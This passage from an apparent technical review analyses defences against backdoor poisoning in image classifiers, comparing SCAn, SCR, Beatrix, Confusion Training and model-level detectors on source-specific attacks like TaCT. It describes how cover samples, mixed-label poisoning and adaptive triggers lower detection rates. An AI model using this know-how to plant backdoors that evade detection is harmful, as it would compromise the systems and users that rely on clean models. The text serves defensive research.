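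On the two larger datasets, the number of poisoned images is a better candidate explanation for SCAn's misses. On Tiny ImageNet, SCAn missed the three attacks with the fewest poisoned images, between 200 and 300, and found all six with 1,000 or more. TaCT was one of the three missed, with 200. For a class of 500 clean images and a gap of the same size, $J$ is less than half as large with 200 poisoned images as with 1,000. The pattern on CIFAR-100 is similar but less consistent, since SCAn found a blended trigger with 500 poisoned images but missed one of the attacks by Qi and colleagues that also had 500. Running TaCT on Tiny ImageNet with 1,000 poisoned images would show whether the source restriction makes any difference.

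The choice of network may also matter. Tang and colleagues took their clean images from the test set in these comparisons, but SCAn applies the resulting $S_\varepsilon$ to training images, which training has pulled closer together. A test image that the network classifies with low confidence lies between two classes, so test images probably vary most along the lines between class centres. If a stickered stop sign keeps some of its stop-sign features, it differs from the clean speed-limit signs along one of those lines. SCAn would then discount the difference it relies on to detect the poisoned images. The mismatch should be worse in a deep network that fits its training data almost perfectly, such as ResNet-18, than in a small one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to test by estimating $S_\varepsilon$ once from held-out images and once from clean training images.

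Tang and colleagues also tried to evade SCAn. They searched for a trigger that would lower the target class's $J^*$, retraining the network at each of 10,000 steps. The search took a month and made no real progress, but it changed only the trigger. Qi and colleagues changed which triggered images keep their correct labels, and SCAn removed none of the poison from either of their attacks.

### SCR: rebuilding each image from clean ones

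SCAn describes ordinary variation with one covariance for all classes. SCR, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, instead estimates what each image would look like if it were clean. It works as follows:

1. Take an image with the label "speed limit" and find the weighted average of the clean speed-limit references that comes closest to its representation. The weights must be at least zero and add up to one.
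2. Subtract this reconstruction and keep the remainder, called the residual.
3. For each class, fit the residuals with two normal distributions, one centred at zero and one centred at an unknown shift $u$.
4. Compare the length of $u$ across classes and continue only with classes that exceed the median by more than ten times the MAD.
5. In those classes, measure how far each residual extends in the direction of $u$, and flag the image if this exceeds a threshold set from the clean references.

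The earlier three-number example shows why subtraction helps. Brightness and distance took values of 5 or −5, and the third number was 0 for clean images and 1 for poisoned ones. Suppose the clean references include one image for each combination of brightness and distance. The best reconstruction of a poisoned image at (5, −5, 1) is (5, −5, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 1). A poisoned image at (−5, 5, 1) leaves the same residual, although the two images were originally far apart. Clean images leave a residual of zero, so the only remaining difference is the small one that a principal-component plot and 2-means both missed.

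Real references won't cover every kind of speed-limit sign, so clean images also leave residuals. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images share. A foggy photograph and a tilted one may both be hard to rebuild, but their residuals should differ.

The table shows how SCR and other detectors performed against TaCT when given the same 30 clean images per class. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

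| Detector, against TaCT | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | missed the class | missed the class | missed the class |
| Beatrix | 46.5% / 2.7% | 3.2% / 4.2% | 35.0% / 5.2% |
| Beatrix, modified training | 91.0% / 5.0% | 17.6% / 5.0% | 79.0% / 5.0% |
| Confusion Training | 82.7% / 5.0% | 95.2% / 1.5% | 99.5% / 1.6% |
| SCR | 99.8% / 5.9% | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 0.6% |

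SCR's false positive rate was higher for TaCT than for any other attack on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 5.94%, compared with an average of 1.96% over twelve attacks. Cover samples might be part of the reason, because if the trigger shifts the representations of stickered yield signs too, "yield" could also pass the class test, and SCR would flag its cover samples. At most, cover samples could account for about half of the false positives on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and about three quarters on CIFAR-100. A defender would not mind losing those images, but the rest must be ordinary clean images.

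Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SCR to see which ones mattered. The results are averages over all the attacks, so they don't show what happens under TaCT in particular:

| Version of SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Subtract the class average | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.0% | 44.4% / 0.0% |
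| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.1% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0.0% | 65.6% / 0.0% |
| Score images by residual length | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.0% | 25.5% / 0.0% |
| Skip the class test | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

Subtracting the nearest reference fails at the class test, since it flags no images on two datasets. This is probably because a single reference has its own peculiarities, and subtracting it adds them to the residuals of every class, so the target class no longer stands out.

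The most worrying result is in the last row, where the threshold for single images, meant to flag 1% of clean ones, flags about half when SCR applies it to every class. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR chooses the direction $u$ to fit the images under inspection, so those images score higher along it than the references do. SCR's overall false positive rate is therefore low almost entirely because it doesn't examine most classes. A defender should expect to lose a large share of the clean images in any class that SCR does examine. This fits the earlier estimate that up to 58% of the target class's clean images were lost under TaCT on CIFAR-10.

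Even so, the losses did little harm to the retrained networks. Averaged over the attacks, attack success fell below 1% on every dataset, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that of a network trained after perfect removal. Accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than after perfect removal. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left attack success at 60% to 94%.

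The class test relies on one target class standing out from the others, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. The method also needs clean references for every class. It performed poorly with very few references and improved up to about 30 per class. Part of the reason is that the threshold in the last step is higher when there are fewer references, because their spread is harder to estimate. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the references' average score with 30 references, but 8 above with three, and few poisoned images would score that high.

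Some of SCR's advantage may come from the layer it uses, which is the output of ResNet-18's last convolutional block before the network averages it over positions in the image. A sticker that always appears in the same corner could show up clearly in that output and more faintly after averaging. However, SCR performed about as well with three other network architectures, and it flagged no class in unpoisoned versions of the three datasets.

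Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks in their main comparison and, separately, against an attack designed to evade it. Of the twelve, the closest to such an attack is the blended attack by Qi and colleagues, which aims to remove latent separability. SCR caught between 98.6% and 99.8% of that attack's poisoned samples. All these results come from the group that designed SCR, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

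### Beatrix and Confusion Training

Beatrix compares each image with clean references of the same class using Gram matrices, which contain the product of every pair of features. For example, some clean speed-limit signs might have a strong "yellow" feature and others a strong "red" one, but none has both. If a stop sign with a sticker has both, each feature is within the usual range for speed-limit signs, but their product is far outside its usual range. This method seems well suited to detecting a backdoor that requires a sticker and a stop sign together.

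In tests by Yang and colleagues, Beatrix found only 46.5% of TaCT's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. It also found only 26.5% of the samples with an ordinary BadNets patch on CIFAR-100, so its failure there isn't limited to source-specific backdoors.

Training the network with sharpness-aware minimisation raised Beatrix's detection rate for TaCT from 46.5% to 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.0% to 79.0% on Tiny ImageNet. This method searches for parameters at which the loss stays low even after small changes to them, and it tends to amplify the activations that a backdoor causes. How well poisoned samples mix with clean ones therefore depends partly on how the defender trains the network.

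Confusion Training goes further in this direction by deliberately disrupting training with wrong labels. It detected more than 80% of the poisoned samples on every dataset for only three attacks, including TaCT.

That is surprising at first, because a source-specific backdoor needs the features of the source class, which the wrong labels should make hard to use. A possible explanation is that Confusion Training turns TaCT back into a source-agnostic backdoor. The CIFAR-10 test used 1,000 poisoned images and 1,500 cover samples. If the cover samples came evenly from three classes, as in the original setup, the target was still the most common label for an image with the trigger. A network that can't recognise stop signs does best by predicting "speed limit" for every image with a sticker. It then fits all the poisoned samples and none of the cover samples, which lets the defender find the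 poison. If this is right, the leakage rate in the confused network should be high, which would be simple to check.

### Judging a finished model without its training data

A company that downloads a trained network usually has no training set to search. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, judge the whole model, and their defender has no images at all, clean or poisoned. Their method measures how strongly one class's representations hold out against another's. Take a representation $v_b$ of class $b$ and mix in a share $\beta$ of a representation $v_k$ of class $k$. The relative competition score is the smallest share that changes the output to $k$:

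$$\text{RCS}_{b\to k} = \min\big\{\beta : f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k\big) = k\big\},$$

where $f_c$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer.

If that part is linear and only the two classes compete, the score is $L_b/(L_b+L_k)$, where $L_b$ is the lead of $b$ over $k$ at $v_b$ and $L_k$ is the lead of $k$ over $b$ at $v_k$. Two classes with equal leads score 0.5. A source-agnostic trigger has to overturn every class's lead, so triggered images may have a very large lead themselves. If their lead is 24 and the other class has an ordinary lead of 8, they score 0.75. A source class with a lead of only 3 against the same 8 scores 0.27.

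Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in single CIFAR-10 networks. The target class of a source-agnostic backdoor had an average score of 0.65, and the source class of a source-specific one had 0.32. In a benign network, the two averages they give are 0.52 and 0.44. They attribute the low score to the trigger easily affecting the source class. But a low average over every competing class seems to require that the source class be easy to push towards all of them, and it is less clear why being easy to push towards one target would make it so.

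Since the defender has no images, the method constructs representations for each label by optimisation and computes the scores from those. It then checks whether the scores fall outside the range expected of benign models. In tests on more than 10,000 networks, it improved the average true positive rate by 27.72% against source-specific attacks, compared with 17.05% against source-agnostic ones. The gain is larger for source-specific attacks partly because several of the methods used for comparison, including Neural Cleanse, look for triggers that work on every class and so do poorly on these attacks. The method can show that a model has a backdoor, but not which training images to delete.

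*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) builds on detectors that search for an input with an extreme score for each class. Such a detector can mistake an ordinary class for the target if the class is very easy to recognise. The paper's method discourages the search from using the class's normal features, which it identifies from as few as ten clean images per class.

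They justify this with a linear classifier. Suppose the clean training images of two classes all lie along the first of two axes. An ordinary class has weights (5, 0), while the target class has weights (3, 1) because the poisoned images added a component along the second axis. The highest score that an input of length one can reach is 5 for the ordinary class and about 3.2 for the target, so the ordinary class wrongly stands out. If the input must be at right angles to the class's clean images, the highest score is 0 for the ordinary class and 1 for the target, so the target stands out.

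In a real network the separation is less clear, so the method penalizes similarity to the clean features instead of forbidding it. The same penalty can be added to several existing detectors. It worked best with MMBD, which searches for the input that gives one class the largest lead over all others.

To make detection harder, they also introduce a "mixed-label" attack, in which triggered images from the source classes get the target label and triggered images from other classes keep their correct labels. This attack combines the same elements as TaCT, although they present it as new. The main difference is that the correctly labelled images can come from every class outside the source and target classes, whereas Tang and colleagues used two or three cover classes in their detector tests.

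The tests are useful here because they compare the same triggers and the same amounts of mislabelled poison with and without cover samples. On CIFAR-10 with one source class, the detectors found the backdoor and named the right target class in the following shares of trials:

| Trigger | MMBD, no cover samples | MMBD, cover samples | With penalty, no cover samples | With penalty, cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
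| BadNets patch | 66% | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Chessboard pattern | 32% | 0% | 78% | 66% |
| Single pixel | 68% | 20% | 100% | 94% |
| Blended pattern | 52% | 12% | 84% | 78% |

Cover samples lowered detection for every trigger, with or without the penalty. This is good evidence that they weaken the trigger's effect on the network as a whole, and it doesn't depend on two-dimensional plots. But each percentage comes from only ten networks, with five runs of the detector on each, so a difference of a few points means little. The other datasets also had a few exceptions. On GTSRB, for instance, cover samples raised MMBD's detection of a blended trigger from 52% to 68%.

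The penalty discourages the detector from using the features of clean target images, yet it improved detection for all four triggers. If a source-specific backdoor worked entirely through those features, the penalty should have hidden it, so some of the backdoor's effect must lie outside them. That part may come from the source class as well as the trigger, because a stop sign with a sticker on it still has the features of a stop sign.

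Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested this assumption by using pieces of the target class's own images as triggers. MMBD with the penalty still detected at least 90% of these backdoors. It did much worse against source-specific attacks with subtler triggers. At the low poisoning rates tested, it detected 20% of the attacks that slightly warped the image and 36% of those that reduced its colours.
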